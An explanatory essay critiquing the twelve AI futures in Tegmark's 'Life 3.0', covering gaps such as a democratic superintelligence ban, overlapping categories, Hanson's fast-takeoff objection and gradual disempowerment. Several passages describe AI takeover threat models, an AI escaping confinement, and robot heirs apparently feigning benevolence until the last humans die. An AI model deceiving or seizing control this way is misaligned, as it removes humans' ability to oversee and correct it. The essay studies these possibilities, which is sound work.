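# Critiques of the Twelve AI Futures in Max Tegmark's Life 3.0

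## The twelve scenarios and what a list of futures can be judged on

*Life 3.0* (2017), by Max Tegmark, is a popular-science book about how artificial intelligence (AI) could affect human life over the coming decades and millennia. Tegmark teaches physics at MIT and heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on extreme risks from technology. The title comes from his division of life into three stages. Evolution shapes both the bodies and the behavior of the simplest organisms (Life 1.0). Humans learn much of their behavior but keep the bodies evolution gave them (Life 2.0). A being that could redesign both its body and its behavior, such as an advanced AI, would be Life 3.0.

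The fifth chapter, "Aftermath: The Next 10,000 Years," describes twelve aftermath scenarios, or long-run outcomes for humanity after someone builds superintelligence or something prevents it. Superintelligence means general intelligence far beyond the human level. Some outcomes are pleasant, several are horrible, and in three no humans remain. Together, the twelve stories also form a classification of AI futures, and they are open to objection as a classification.

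Tegmark wants readers to ask what should happen, and he does not present the twelve scenarios as forecasts. At the end of the fourth chapter he calls "what will happen" a trick question. He argues that if a technologically superior alien civilization arrived tomorrow, people could only wonder what would become of them, because they would have no influence over it. But a superior civilization of machines would exist only because humans built it, and the builders have great influence over how it turns out. He made the same point on the web page for the public survey that accompanied the book, *Superintelligence survey* (2017).

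Chapter 5 opens with seven questions about the reader's preferences. Three ask whether there should be superintelligence, whether humans should go on existing, give way to machines or merge with them, and whether humans or machines should be in control. The other four ask whether AIs should be conscious, whether to maximize good experiences or minimize suffering, whether life should spread into the cosmos, and whether a civilization needs a purpose that the reader can sympathize with. Tegmark suggests that readers write down their answers, read the scenarios, and see whether they have changed their minds.

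### The twelve scenarios

Tegmark defines each scenario in a line or two and then describes it at length. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017), a summary for the Future of Life Institute, repeats the short definitions almost word for word. The definitions are condensed below, with answers to three questions similar to the first three Tegmark asks his readers. A cyborg is a human with machine parts, and an upload is a human mind that runs as software.

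| Scenario | Definition | Does superintelligence exist? | Do humans survive? | Who holds final control? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences coexist peacefully thanks to property rights | Yes, several | Yes | Property owners, the strongest of them AIs |
| Benevolent dictator | An AI openly runs society and enforces strict rules, and most people approve | Yes | Yes | The AI |
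| Egalitarian utopia | Humans, cyborgs and uploads coexist peacefully without property and with a guaranteed income | No | Yes | Humans |
| Gatekeeper | A superintelligence interferes only as much as it must to prevent a second one | Yes, one | Yes | The AI on that one matter, humans on the rest |
| Protector god | A nearly all-powerful AI promotes human happiness, preserves people's feeling of control and hides so well that many doubt it exists | Yes | Yes | The AI, in secret |
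| Enslaved god | Humans confine a superintelligence and use the technology and wealth it produces, for good or ill | Yes | Yes | The humans who hold it |
| Conquerors | AI takes control and gets rid of humans by a method they do not even understand | Yes | No | AI |
| Descendants | AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, so that people see them as worthy heirs | Yes | No | AI |
| Zookeeper | An all-powerful AI keeps some humans, who feel like zoo animals and lament their fate | Yes | Some | The AI |
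| 1984 | A human-led surveillance state bans certain AI research and permanently blocks superintelligence | No | Yes | The state |
| Reversion | Humanity returns to a pre-technological society in the style of the Amish | No | Yes | Humans |
| Self-destruction | Humanity drives itself extinct by other means before anyone builds superintelligence | No | No | Nobody |

Conn's wording mostly settles the first two questions, but it is often vague on control, so the answers there draw on the longer stories in the book. In the libertarian utopia, every intelligent being has property rights, but competing superintelligences own most of the zones where the machines live, and nobody else could challenge their power. Humans keep their land because the machines have agreed to respect their ownership. The gatekeeper stops people from building a rival but otherwise leaves them to run their own affairs,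 and would not step in even if they were about to drive themselves extinct. In the 1984 scenario, power lies with a bureaucracy whose rules nobody can change, rather than with a dictator.

The table's entry for Reversion needs the most care, because the short definition mentions no superintelligence, yet in the full story a superintelligence causes most of the collapse. It is Prometheus, the AI that a company's secret "Omega" team builds in the book's opening tale. An engineered pandemic cuts the population to about 100 million, robots under Prometheus's control raze the cities and remove every trace of modern technology, and a thermonuclear explosion then destroys Prometheus and the last robots. The table's "no" is therefore right only about the end state, meaning the lasting condition in which a scenario settles. Self-destruction raises a smaller problem of the same kind, because the ways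 Tegmark says humanity might kill itself include swarms of armed drones, which run on AI far below the human level.

The first two questions divide the scenarios into four groups. Six have both superintelligence and surviving humans, two have superintelligence without humans, three have humans without superintelligence, and one, self-destruction, has neither. Half the list is therefore about how people might live alongside a superintelligence. Those six scenarios differ in who is in charge, how the AI treats people and, in the protector god scenario, whether people know the AI exists.

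Tegmark also spends time on what is wrong with each future. Life under the benevolent dictator is free of poverty and disease, but many people come to find their pleasant lives meaningless because the AI has already done all the science and will supply anything they ask for. The protector god lets some preventable suffering go on because too many rescues would reveal its existence. Tegmark ends the chapter by saying that all twelve futures contain something objectionable and that his friends and colleagues could not agree at all on which are desirable.

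The short definitions help less with the other four of Tegmark's opening questions. An enslaved god might suffer in its prison, enjoy its work, or have no experiences at all, and Tegmark discusses all of these possibilities under one heading. A reader who cares most about machine consciousness would want to split that scenario before ranking it.

### What Tegmark claims for the list

Tegmark says twice that the list is incomplete. Just before defining the scenarios, he writes, "This obviously isn't an exhaustive list," and adds that he chose it "to span the spectrum of possibilities." At the end of the chapter, he repeats that the list is incomplete and admits that many of the scenarios are "thin on details." A critic who proposes a thirteenth future is therefore only confirming what Tegmark conceded in 2017.

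The second passage, however, also contains a bolder claim. Tegmark says he has tried to be inclusive, covering everything from high-tech to no-tech futures and "describing all the central hopes and fears expressed in the literature." That could turn out to be false. If the twelve scenarios omit a future that was already a central hope or fear among people writing about AI in 2017, the list falls short of his own aim. Omitting an obscure future, or one nobody had thought of until later, would not count against him in this way.

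Nor did he leave the twelve unsorted. A second table, headed "Properties of AI Aftermath Scenarios," follows the definitions, and the chapter's closing summary divides the list by what becomes of superintelligence and of humanity:

- Superintelligence coexists peacefully with humans, either because they force it to (enslaved god) or because it wants to (libertarian utopia, protector god, benevolent dictator, zookeeper).
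- Something prevents superintelligence: an AI (gatekeeper), humans (1984), deliberate forgetting of the technology (reversion) or a lack of incentives to build it (egalitarian utopia).
- Humanity goes extinct, and either AIs replace it (conquerors, descendants) or nothing does (self-destruction).

Each scenario appears once. The gatekeeper is a superintelligence, but it is in the prevention group because it prevents the creation of another.

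The book had already been a *New York Times* bestseller when Tegmark appeared on Ask A Biologist, an Arizona State University program. *In ‘Life 3.0,’ Max Tegmark Explores a Robotic Utopia — or Dystopia*, a friendly review in Undark by the science journalist Dan Falk, reported good reviews in *Science*, *Nature* and quite a few newspapers. Impett's *Prometheus Wired*, an essay for the *New Left Review*, was cooler, and introduced the book right after complaining about alarmist "non-fiction" on AI. Few reviewers discussed the twelve scenarios at length. Falk gave them one paragraph, naming five and mentioning the "handy table." Smolin's *The Prospects of the Mankind in the Era of Technological Singularity*, a Russian scholarly review, took them much as Tegmark meant them, as options to think about because nobody can predict how AI will develop. Most objections to the twelve as a classification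 have to be drawn from later writing on AI futures, which is rarely about Tegmark.

### Standards for a list of futures

A list like this can go wrong by leaving futures out or describing the same one twice. It can also fail to explain how the world would get to each future, present one culture's assumptions as universal, or offer nothing useful to people who have decisions to make.

The standards for gaps and overlaps come from the theory of classification. A typology, which is a set of categories for sorting the cases in some domain, is exhaustive if every possible case falls into some category. Its categories are mutually exclusive if no case falls into more than one. Yes-or-no questions are the surest way to meet both standards. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) uses one to sort futures in which AI leads to the death of all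 or almost all humans. It first asks whether an intent to kill lay behind the deaths, and every such future gets exactly one answer. It then divides the intentional cases by who had the intent: states, institutions, individuals or the AI itself. These categories can overlap, since a state and its AI could share an intent, and the taxonomy would need a rule for such cases.

Tegmark instead gathered futures that other people had already imagined. The egalitarian utopia comes from Marshall Brain's novel *Manna*, the idea of a gatekeeper from his friend and colleague Anthony Aguirre, and the descendants from the roboticist Hans Moravec. A list collected this way can have gaps or overlaps. Tegmark says outright that his is not exhaustive, and he does not claim anywhere in the chapter that the categories are mutually exclusive.

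The route to a future matters because two worlds can reach the same end state by paths that call for different precautions. In a fast takeoff, AI goes from subhuman to vastly superhuman within days rather than decades, and whoever controls it might soon control everything. A world run by one entity is called unipolar. Slower progress is more likely to lead to a multipolar world, in which several powers or AI systems hold control. There could also be no moment of takeover. In what later writers call gradual disempowerment, people slowly lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, culture and government.

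*Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) builds its list of futures around the routes that lead to them, and it has only four outcomes. In the first, a single superintelligence gains a decisive advantage. In the second, politics or the interactions among many agents prevent any one agent from gaining such an advantage. In the third, a single winner is impossible, and many interdependent AIs form an ecosystem that is virtually unstoppable. In the fourth, machines never get past the subhuman level. Takahashi names six constraints that could decide which outcome occurs, including limits on a machine's autonomy, its ability to improve its own structure, its energy efficiency and how quickly it can update physical infrastructure. Someone who learned more about these limits would have reason to shift their expectations from one outcome to another.

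Tegmark's definitions contain little of this. He discusses slow and multipolar development in chapter 4, and in chapter 5 he explains how some of the scenarios could begin. The benevolent dictator can arise if the Omegas hand control to Prometheus, and the enslaved god can arise if they never do and Prometheus never breaks out. But he does not claim that the twelve scenarios show the routes to each future, and the egalitarian utopia may not be an end state. He doubts it would last, because technical progress would eventually produce superintelligence and turn it into one of the other scenarios.

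A list of futures is culturally neutral to the extent that its categories do not presuppose the values, institutions or stories of one part of the world. It is fair to ask whether Tegmark's list is neutral, since one scenario is named after an English novel and another is modeled on the Amish. Tegmark does not claim that it is. The closest he comes is his remark about the hopes and fears in the literature, and a survey of that literature can include only the perspectives of the people who wrote it.

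How useful a list of futures is for making decisions depends on the decision. The Centre for Future Generations, a Brussels think tank, wrote five AI scenarios to inform choices under deep uncertainty, where nobody can put trustworthy odds on what will happen. It arranges them by the speed of AI progress and by how concentrated the development of the most advanced systems is. A government can try to track both, and might be able to change the second. The full study also includes policy recommendations.

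Tegmark offers the scenarios to fuel "contemplation and conversation," so that people know which direction to steer in and do not end up in the wrong future through poor planning. Choosing a direction comes before alignment, the work of making an AI system's goals match what people want of it, which he discusses two chapters later. It would therefore be unfair to fault the twelve scenarios for not being an engineering plan. It is fairer to ask how much people would achieve by agreeing on the future they want, and Tegmark himself gives a reason to doubt that agreement would be enough. In the section on self-destruction, he describes a nuclear war that starts by accident although no reasonable leader wants it, and concludes that "nobody wanting it isn't necessarily enough to prevent it."

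## Whether the list is complete and its categories distinct

Tegmark concedes that his list is incomplete, so the importance of any gap depends on how easy it is to notice and whether he set out to cover the missing future.

The twelve scenarios cover all four combinations of whether superintelligence exists and whether humans survive, so the list is complete at this coarsest level.

That standard is low, because four well-chosen scenarios would meet it as easily as twelve. The question of whether humans survive also lacks a clear answer in some cases. In *Manna*, the novel that inspired the egalitarian utopia, people called Vites spend nearly all their lives in virtual reality while a computer network maintains their bodies. Tegmark thinks their natural next step would be to discard their brains and upload their minds. If everyone did that, whether humans had survived would depend on whether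 an upload counts as human. His opening questions treat uploading as a separate option, but the whole species doesn't upload in any of the twelve scenarios.

### Why nobody builds superintelligence

The list has larger gaps in its explanations for why superintelligence might not be built. Tegmark's closing summary lists four for worlds where people still exist: a gatekeeper AI, a surveillance state, deliberate forgetting and a lack of incentives. He leaves out the possibilities that nobody can build it and that free people forbid it.

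The historian Bess (2020), in *Plan B for Strong AI*, sorts expert visions of the future with six nested questions, the first of which is whether superintelligent machines are possible. Bess reports that most researchers think they are. The future expected by those who disagree has no clear place among the twelve. The egalitarian utopia comes closest, but Tegmark complains that *Manna* never explains why superintelligence has not arrived, and he expects that it eventually would. Tegmark does acknowledge in chapter 4 that some experts think human-level AI will never come, or not for centuries, and he says the chapter assumes that it will. Carrying that assumption into chapter 5 is reasonable in a book about advanced AI.

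No scenario has a free society that bans certain kinds of AI research by law or treaty and otherwise goes on much as before, and this omission is harder to excuse. In the 1984 scenario humans do forbid such research, but through a global police state that lasts for millennia.

Tegmark explains why he left this out in the section on 1984, where he says that "the only viable path to broad relinquishment of technology" is a global totalitarian state. He notes that the futurist Ray Kurzweil and the engineer K. Eric Drexler came to the same conclusion. If some countries give up a powerful technology and others keep it, he argues, those that keep it gain enough wealth and power to take over. In his example, China invented gunpowder but lost the First Opium War to Britain because Europeans had worked harder on guns.

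This argument supports worldwide enforcement better than it supports totalitarianism. Tegmark gives a counterexample one chapter earlier, where he imagines a world government that works like a federation, with police to enforce the laws but no armies. He thinks such a world would probably be stable and that present technology could coordinate it, although today's population might be unable or unwilling to make the switch. A federation like that could ban superintelligence. Getting there might be very hard, but the same is true of most of the futures on his list.

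How much policing a ban on superintelligence needs depends on what it takes to build it. Inspectors can watch data centers if superintelligence requires enormous ones, but if a few people with ordinary computers could build it, somebody would have to watch everyone, and Tegmark's pessimism would look much better founded. Scher (2025), in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, proposes a global treaty under which an international body would monitor AI development, enforce a ban on large-scale training and restrict research. Scher models the treaty on past arms control agreements and admits that it would be difficult to check compliance, particularly to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work. Of the treaty's measures, the limits on research would come closest to the 1984 scenario, since researchers can work out ideas almost anywhere.

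### Where Tegmark stands now

Tegmark now campaigns for the kind of future he left out of his list. In October 2025, his Future of Life Institute released a "Statement on Superintelligence" signed by many prominent people. Enterprise AI World's *Several Top Names Call for Action on the Regulation and Prohibition* quotes its central demand, a "prohibition on the development of superintelligence," which would last until there is broad scientific consensus that the work will be safe and controllable, and strong public support. Tegmark also argued for urgent action in an interview for The World's *Nobel laureates sound the alarm over artificial superintelligence* (2025).

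Tegmark also objects to mass surveillance. In February 2026, after the AI company Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the US Department of War, he condemned "Orwellian AI-enabled domestic mass surveillance" as an affront to dignity and liberty in the Future of Life Institute's *Statement from Max Tegmark on the Department of War’s ultimatum* (2026). He was discussing surveillance in general, not the enforcement of a ban. Still, someone who wants superintelligence prohibited and rejects Orwellian methods wants a scenario that is not among the twelve.

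Anthony Aguirre, who gave Tegmark the idea of the gatekeeper, similarly proposes in Chapter 8 of his essay *Keep the Future Human* (2025) that people prevent even artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at roughly the human level. He insists that AGI is not inevitable.

Legislators have taken up the idea too. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reports on bills in the United States and the United Kingdom. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, on September 3, 2026. It would pause AI development and outlaw superintelligent systems, with the penalty given in the title of Tangermann (2026), *Bernie Sanders Proposes Banning Superintelligent AI and Imprisoning Developers for 20 Years*. It has not become law. The cognitive scientist Marcus (2026), in *The new Sanders-Casar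 Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, thinks a temporary pause may be necessary, perhaps for years, but opposes the bill as a "permanent, unilateral ban." An American law would not bind other countries, a problem Tegmark raised in 2017 and one that a treaty would at least address.

None of these people were criticizing the twelve scenarios, but their proposals bear on the list because Tegmark claimed to have covered the central hopes and fears in the literature. He knew about this hope, since his section on 1984 discusses the environmentalist Bill McKibben and others who would allow a new technology only if people were confident that it would do more good than harm. He dismissed their approach in a paragraph and gave a scenario only to its totalitarian version. By his own standard that was a gap in 2017, and it has become much more conspicuous since. The Future of Life Institute's *The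 U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 64% of the 2,000 American adults surveyed said that superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The institute campaigns for a ban, but even if the true share is a good deal lower, many people hold a view that is missing from the twelve.

A defender could answer that a halt is a stage on the way to some other future, not a long-run outcome that belongs on the list. This objection has some force against the October 2025 statement, which specifies when the ban should end, and more against a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group would slow research, force AI companies to be more open and spread power across more companies and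 countries. But Tegmark did not apply that rule to his own scenarios. He expects the egalitarian utopia to turn into something else, and he says reversion gives humanity "over a millennium" and probably cannot last indefinitely. A ban that held for a few centuries would qualify for the list equally well.

### Where the categories overlap

Tegmark's categories fail to be distinct in two ways. Some futures fit two categories, and some categories hold futures so different that the label gives little information about them.

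Tegmark himself points out one overlap. He writes that the conquerors and descendants scenarios are "remarkably similar in the grand scheme of things," because over the billions of years ahead they differ only in how the last humans are treated and what those humans believe will happen after them. He wonders whether the lovable robot children might be playing along until their parents die happy, before turning to making paper clips. Suppose an AI decides that humans are a waste of resources and removes them with charming robot children and a one-child policy. It fits the definition of conquerors because it has taken control and got rid of people by a method they do not understand, but it fits descendants equally well because it has also given them a graceful exit and left them proud of their heirs.

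The gatekeeper overlaps with several scenarios because its definition requires only that it prevent a second superintelligence. The definition leaves open who owns property, how people govern themselves and whether they are happy. Tegmark suggests that a gatekeeper could keep humans in charge of their egalitarian utopia more or less indefinitely. That world would belong to both scenarios, although the description of the egalitarian utopia excludes superintelligence. A gatekeeper could also coexist with a brutal dictatorship, since it would not step in to prevent great suffering. The benevolent dictator also acts as a gatekeeper, because one of its universal rules forbids anyone to build a rival.

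The zookeeper and benevolent dictator scenarios are hard to tell apart for another reason. Tegmark writes that the dictator has made Earth "a highly enriched zoo environment." In both scenarios an all-powerful AI houses and feeds people who cannot overrule it. The short definitions distinguish the two largely by how people feel, since most people under the dictator approve, while the zookeeper's humans lament their fate. The zookeeper also keeps only some humans and attends to little beyond their basic needs, while the dictator provides education and fun as well. But Tegmark describes another way to reach the zookeeper scenario, in which a friendly AI keeps at least a billion people "safe and happy" with virtual reality and drugs. If those people are content, the scenario contradicts its own definition. And many of the dictator's subjects come to find their lives meaningless, so a change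 in public opinion alone could move the same world from one category to the other.

The enslaved god scenario has the opposite defect, because it groups very different worlds together. Its definition does not specify who controls the AI, so a democracy's AI and a tyrant's AI count as the same scenario. Tegmark's examples range from a global utopia without disease, poverty or crime to a regime whose rulers are treated as gods and keep other people as sex slaves and gladiators. The categories can still be mutually exclusive, since both worlds fall only under this heading. But the list treats the last generation's feelings about extinction as grounds for a separate category, while ignoring whether everyone alive is free or enslaved.

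### How the labels shift in use

Later summaries show how easily writers lose track of the definitions behind the scenarios' short names. SuperSummary's study guide to Tegmark's book says that all the scenarios take place after AI has surpassed human-level intelligence, which is wrong for self-destruction, the egalitarian utopia and 1984. A widely read online encyclopedia article on the book goes further and describes an AI in all four of the scenarios that end without superintelligence.

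| Scenario | In the book | In the encyclopedia article |
|---|---|---|
| Egalitarian utopia | People live well without property, and superintelligence does not exist | A highly advanced and fair AI makes sure that everyone shares equally |
| 1984 | A human-led state blocks superintelligence | A government or corporation uses superintelligence to watch and control people |
| Reversion | A planned campaign wipes out modern technology | Humanity gives up advanced technology after an AI disaster |
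| Self-destruction | Humanity kills itself before anyone builds superintelligence | A badly designed AI system sets off the catastrophe |

The change to 1984 distorts the list most. A regime that uses a superintelligence to control its population is a case of the enslaved god with bad masters, so the altered version duplicates another scenario and removes the only one in which a state prevents superintelligence. Careless summaries are weak evidence against the original definitions, which are clear enough on these points, and Conn, who kept close to Tegmark's wording, made none of these mistakes. But the names can mislead readers. "1984" suggests surveillance technology much more readily than a research ban, and a table headed "AI Aftermath Scenarios" gives little indication that in a third of its entries the superintelligence never arrives or does not last.

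The reviewer Jordan complains in *Thinking about Max Tegmark's Life 3.0* that Tegmark puts everything into "nice boxes." He grants that this makes difficult material easier to digest, but he thinks it narrows the book, because Tegmark allows little interplay between the categories. Jordan never mentions the twelve scenarios, and his examples are instead the three stages of life and the book's treatment of intelligence, memory and misconceptions about AI.

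The complaint is only half right about the twelve scenarios, because Tegmark often describes how they interact. The egalitarian utopia may give way to superintelligence, a gatekeeper could prevent that, and an enslaved god may break out or give its owners the means to destroy themselves. But the tables and names present the scenarios as separate, and later summaries copy those. Jordan's reading of Tegmark is also not always careful. He says Tegmark suggests that everything will work out in the end, which is hard to reconcile with a chapter in which humanity dies out in three of the scenarios.

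### When loose categories are good enough

The best reply to these criticisms is that Tegmark was illustrating possibilities and never promised that his list was complete or that its categories didn't overlap. The categories can still be useful if some futures fit more than one, just as "tragedy" and "comedy" are useful terms even though some plays are both.

The reply works for the purpose of getting readers to examine their preferences, and some of the overlaps even help. The conquerors and descendants scenarios end in nearly the same way, so a reader who hates one but can accept the other learns that they care a great deal about how the last humans feel. Comparing the zookeeper and benevolent dictator scenarios can similarly test whether a reader finds AI rule acceptable as long as its subjects approve of it. Philosophers build pairs of cases like these on purpose, holding most things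 fixed and changing one.

A list of futures can also openly allow its categories to overlap. The online essay *Ranking the endgames of AI development* looks at least a century or two ahead. If the quality of life in a future world depends heavily on where one lives, the essay treats that world as several endgames happening at once. Tegmark's own scenarios also overlap somewhat. His benevolent dictator divides Earth into sectors, including a libertarian one and a traditional one where people live off the land, so this scenario contains small versions of two others.

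The reply fails once people use the list to count or compare futures. If the twelve scenarios overlap, their probabilities can't be expected to add up to 100%. Ranking is also a problem, and Tegmark invites it by telling readers he is curious how they would order the futures "from best to worst." Overlap matters little here, since two similar futures can sit next to each other in the order. But readers can't place the enslaved god without first deciding who owns it. Two readers who agree completely about what makes a society good might still rank it first and last. The reply also doesn't justify leaving out the ban, because readers can't rank an option that is not on the list.

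### Lists built from questions and procedures

More systematic methods can avoid some of these faults, but they involve trade-offs. Critch and Tsimerman sort AI-caused extinctions by who, if anyone, meant to kill, and they put a case that fits more than one category into the first one it fits. They list states before AI, so if a state and its AI both meant to kill, the case goes under states. Under a second rule, if someone means to kill some people and nearly everyone dies, the deaths count as intentional.

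These rules still leave some judgment calls. The order of the categories decides where to place a case that fits more than one, and a different order would have moved the blame from the state to its AI. Tegmark's paper-clip maximizer kills people because it needs their atoms, not out of hostility, so whether it intends to kill is open to argument. The taxonomy is also exhaustive only within the scope its two authors chose. They exclude extinction through infertility or falling birth rates, and apologize in case this is a conceptual or moral failing. Their taxonomy would therefore cover Tegmark's conquerors scenario but not his descendants scenario, in which humanity fades out through a one-child policy.

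Bess's nested questions include the "impossible" branch that Tegmark skipped. Further down, however, Bess asks whether an AI that dominates the world will be malevolent or benevolent, which leaves no obvious place for an indifferent one.

Other researchers generate scenarios by a set procedure. In *Projections of Earth's technosphere*, Haqq-Misra, Profitiliotis and Kopparapu (2024) developed examples of what Earth might look like in 1,000 years, to help astronomers decide what signs of technology to look for on other planets. They used general morphological analysis, which breaks a problem into a few independent factors, combines the possible values of each factor in every way, and removes combinations that contradict themselves. For society at large, the factors were an economy with or without scarcity, rule by one, few, all or none, and a hierarchical or distributed social order, which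 gives 16 combinations (2 × 4 × 2). They built a second table for technology, checked the two against each other and merged similar results until ten scenarios remained. Three have stable societies with no growth, two have collapsed into a stable state, one swings between growth and collapse, and four keep growing.

This method would probably have revealed the ban missing from Tegmark's list. Crossing "people prevent superintelligence" with the four kinds of rule produces, among other combinations, a world where everyone shares in government and superintelligence is forbidden. An author could still reject that world as unrealistic, but would have to do so deliberately and give a reason. Crossing "humans control a superintelligence" with the same four kinds of rule would likewise have split the enslaved god scenario into one version under a tyrant and another under a democracy.

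However, a procedure can only produce scenarios that its factors allow. Haqq-Misra and his colleagues excluded human extinction because they were interested in working civilizations, so their ten scenarios have no counterpart to Tegmark's conquerors, descendants or self-destruction scenarios. The Centre for Future Generations combined the same kind of analysis with expert consultation to produce five AI scenarios. These include a plateau in AI capabilities, which Tegmark's list lacks, but five scenarios cannot cover nearly as wide a range as his twelve.

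AI futures can also be plotted on a chart instead of sorted into categories. Globaia's *How It Could Go* plots 26 of them by how much control humans keep and how much wellbeing results, with eight routes to an AI takeover as a separate layer. On a chart like this, the enslaved god would still need at least two points, but the benevolent dictator and the zookeeper could sit at similar levels of human control and differ in wellbeing, with no need to decide where one category ends and the other begins.

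## Gradual and multipolar routes

*Life 3.0* opens with a company that takes over the world within months using an AI called Prometheus, which reappears in several of the twelve scenarios. In *Tegmark's Book of Foom*, the economist Robin Hanson (2017) argues that the book should not have centered on a sudden takeover. "Foom" is slang for an AI rapidly redesigning its own software and surpassing every rival. Hanson doesn't assess the twelve scenarios as a classification, but his objection is relevant to them because most of the scenarios that include superintelligence put a single AI in control.

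### Hanson's case against a sudden takeover

Hanson begins with what he takes to be the book's core, a fast takeoff by one team. In the opening story, the AI redesigns itself four times in five hours and becomes superhuman at programming AI. Five hours later it can do half the tasks on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs. By the third day it is making world-class animated films, and within months its owners, who have no close rival, control the news media and then the world.

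That is a fair account of the story but not of everything Tegmark says. In chapter 4, he calls both the fast takeoff and the single winner controversial, says "we simply don't know yet," and spends the rest of the chapter on slower and multipolar alternatives. He also explains that the takeover would fail if progress took decades, because competitors would offer the same online work, prices would fall to almost nothing, and the company would never earn the money that brings it to power. He adds that an AI that did human-level work for $1 million an hour would not improve itself, because human programmers would be far cheaper, and that an intelligence explosion would start only once the AI cost much less than they do.

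Hanson also criticizes the kind of AI the story requires, which must become generally intelligent before it is good at anything in particular, and then pick up any skill with little data or hardware. He points out that people don't learn this way. Students mostly learn specific skills and are famously bad at applying them elsewhere. Tegmark supports the idea of a simple, powerful design largely with a suspicion that engineers can find an easier way to build a thinking machine than evolution did. The AI systems of 2026 fit neither picture well, because they are very general but took enormous amounts of data and hardware to build.

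Hanson then argues from history that technology has mostly advanced gradually and that teams have usually had only modest leads over one another. Tegmark himself describes past progress in AI as "fairly steady." Hanson's nearest precedent for a sudden general ability is early humans learning to talk, reason and copy each other, and even they needed roughly a million years to take over.

Hanson thinks Tegmark gives weak reasons for expecting one AI to prevail. A team that improved fast enough could stay ahead, but this doesn't make such speed likely. Tegmark also cites a long trend toward coordination over larger distances, from cells to empires to globalization. Hanson replies that such a slow trend hardly implies that one AI will quickly take over.

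Hanson is right that the book does not show that a fast takeoff is likely. Tegmark can answer that he asked only for humility on the question. But his list of scenarios does not reflect that humility, since only one of the eight with a superintelligence, the libertarian utopia, requires more than one superintelligence.

### Would a balance of power last?

Tegmark gives multipolar futures little space because he doubts they would last. He asks why a balance among superintelligences should remain "stable for millennia" when they could merge or the smartest could take over. He has a similar worry about rival groups of humans who each control an enslaved god. Whichever group believed it had the stronger AI would be tempted to strike first, and the war might leave only one enslaved god.

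In *The dangerous allure of advanced AI*, a review for *Physics Today*, the physicist Keating (2018) asks what happens when two AIs fight over scarce resources. Tegmark answers that one of them probably wins, but he gives this only a few sentences.

The first-strike argument works only if an attacker could expect to escape retaliation. Nuclear powers with unequal arsenals have avoided all-out war partly because even the weaker side could do terrible damage in return. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence could disable a rival before the rival could respond, or whether it would find defense easier than attack.

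The argument from millennia is stronger. If a balance of power had a one-in-a-thousand chance of collapsing each year, it would have about a 37% chance of surviving 1,000 years and almost no chance of surviving the 10,000 years in the chapter's title. But this argument favors a unipolar world only if a unipolar world is much harder to break up than a multipolar one is to unify.

Tegmark's fourth chapter gives reasons to doubt that. A signal takes about a tenth of a second to cross the Earth and return, which would feel like four months to a small, fast AI. A planet-wide AI therefore could not manage every local decision, and Prometheus has to plan carefully so that its scattered parts don't revolt. Tegmark also describes today's world of competing nations and corporations as a Nash equilibrium, a situation in which no party gains by changing its strategy alone. He thinks a unipolar world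 would probably be one too, so by his own account either arrangement could be stable.

*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that powerful agents with conflicting goals, both in nature and among human groups, have often reached arrangements short of catastrophe. This is some evidence against Tegmark's instability argument, but it doesn't show that people would be safe. Several AIs could keep the peace among themselves at humanity's expense, much as European empires divided up most of Africa despite competing fiercely.

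### Takahashi's branch points

Takahashi tries to work out what would determine whether there is one AI or many. The four outcomes are a singleton, a multipolar world, an ecosystem of interdependent AIs, and an upper bound that keeps machines below the human level. A singleton has to be able to counter every possible move by its opponents. In the multipolar world, something like a treaty prevents a singleton, though one could still emerge later. In the ecosystem, people come to depend on AIs that they can't switch off, just as they can't switch off the internet or the power grid.

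Takahashi derives these outcomes from six constraints:

| Constraint | What it limits | Effect on the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Whether a machine can handle varied situations without instructions | If it holds, the result is the upper bound |
| Self-improvement | Whether an AI can design a better version of itself on the same computing power | If it holds, an intelligence explosion is much harder |
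| Energy efficiency | How much computation a given amount of energy can support | Makes performance far above the human level expensive on conventional computers |
| Physical infrastructure | How fast an AI can test and build new hardware | Slows self-improvement to the pace of experiments |
| Relative advantage | How much a lead in computing power helps against rivals | Favors many AIs over one |
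| Locality | How fast a widely spread AI can respond, given the speed of light | Limits what an AI gains by adding distant computers or copies |

A singleton has to overcome or avoid all six. The fifth bears most directly on Tegmark's instability argument. Many prediction problems become so much harder as they grow that large increases in computing power bring only small improvements in foresight. A slightly stronger AI therefore could not rely on defeating its rivals, and would need orders of magnitude more power to be sure of winning. But Takahashi allows that an AI that gained a temporary lead by chance could make it permanent if it acted before the others caught up.

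The scheme favors Hanson's side because Takahashi assumes that inventions spread and that imbalances of power usually even out with time. It also does not distinguish outcomes by how people fare, so a benevolent dictator and a zookeeper would both count as singletons, although a reader of Tegmark might welcome one and dread the other. The scheme adds the ecosystem outcome, in which people can no longer switch AI off even though no AI has taken over.

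### Losing influence without a takeover

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, explain how that dependence could become a permanent loss of control. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, states and cultures broadly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to.
2. People keep these systems on their side partly through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and partly because the systems cannot run without human labor and thought.
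3. As AI replaces that labor and thought, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behavior, AI may pursue the rewards more effectively than people did.
5. Problems in one system spread to the others. Companies can turn wealth into political influence, for example, and use the influence to gain more wealth.
6. People end up unable to command resources or influence outcomes, and perhaps unable to keep themselves alive.

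The second step matters most because governments need citizens to pay taxes and serve in armies. Even a totalitarian regime needs people to staff its police, and those people can refuse orders. A state that drew its revenue from AI companies and its security from machines would have much less reason to listen to its citizens. Kulveit and colleagues compare such a state to those that live on oil money, which depend less on their citizens and tend to be less responsive to them.

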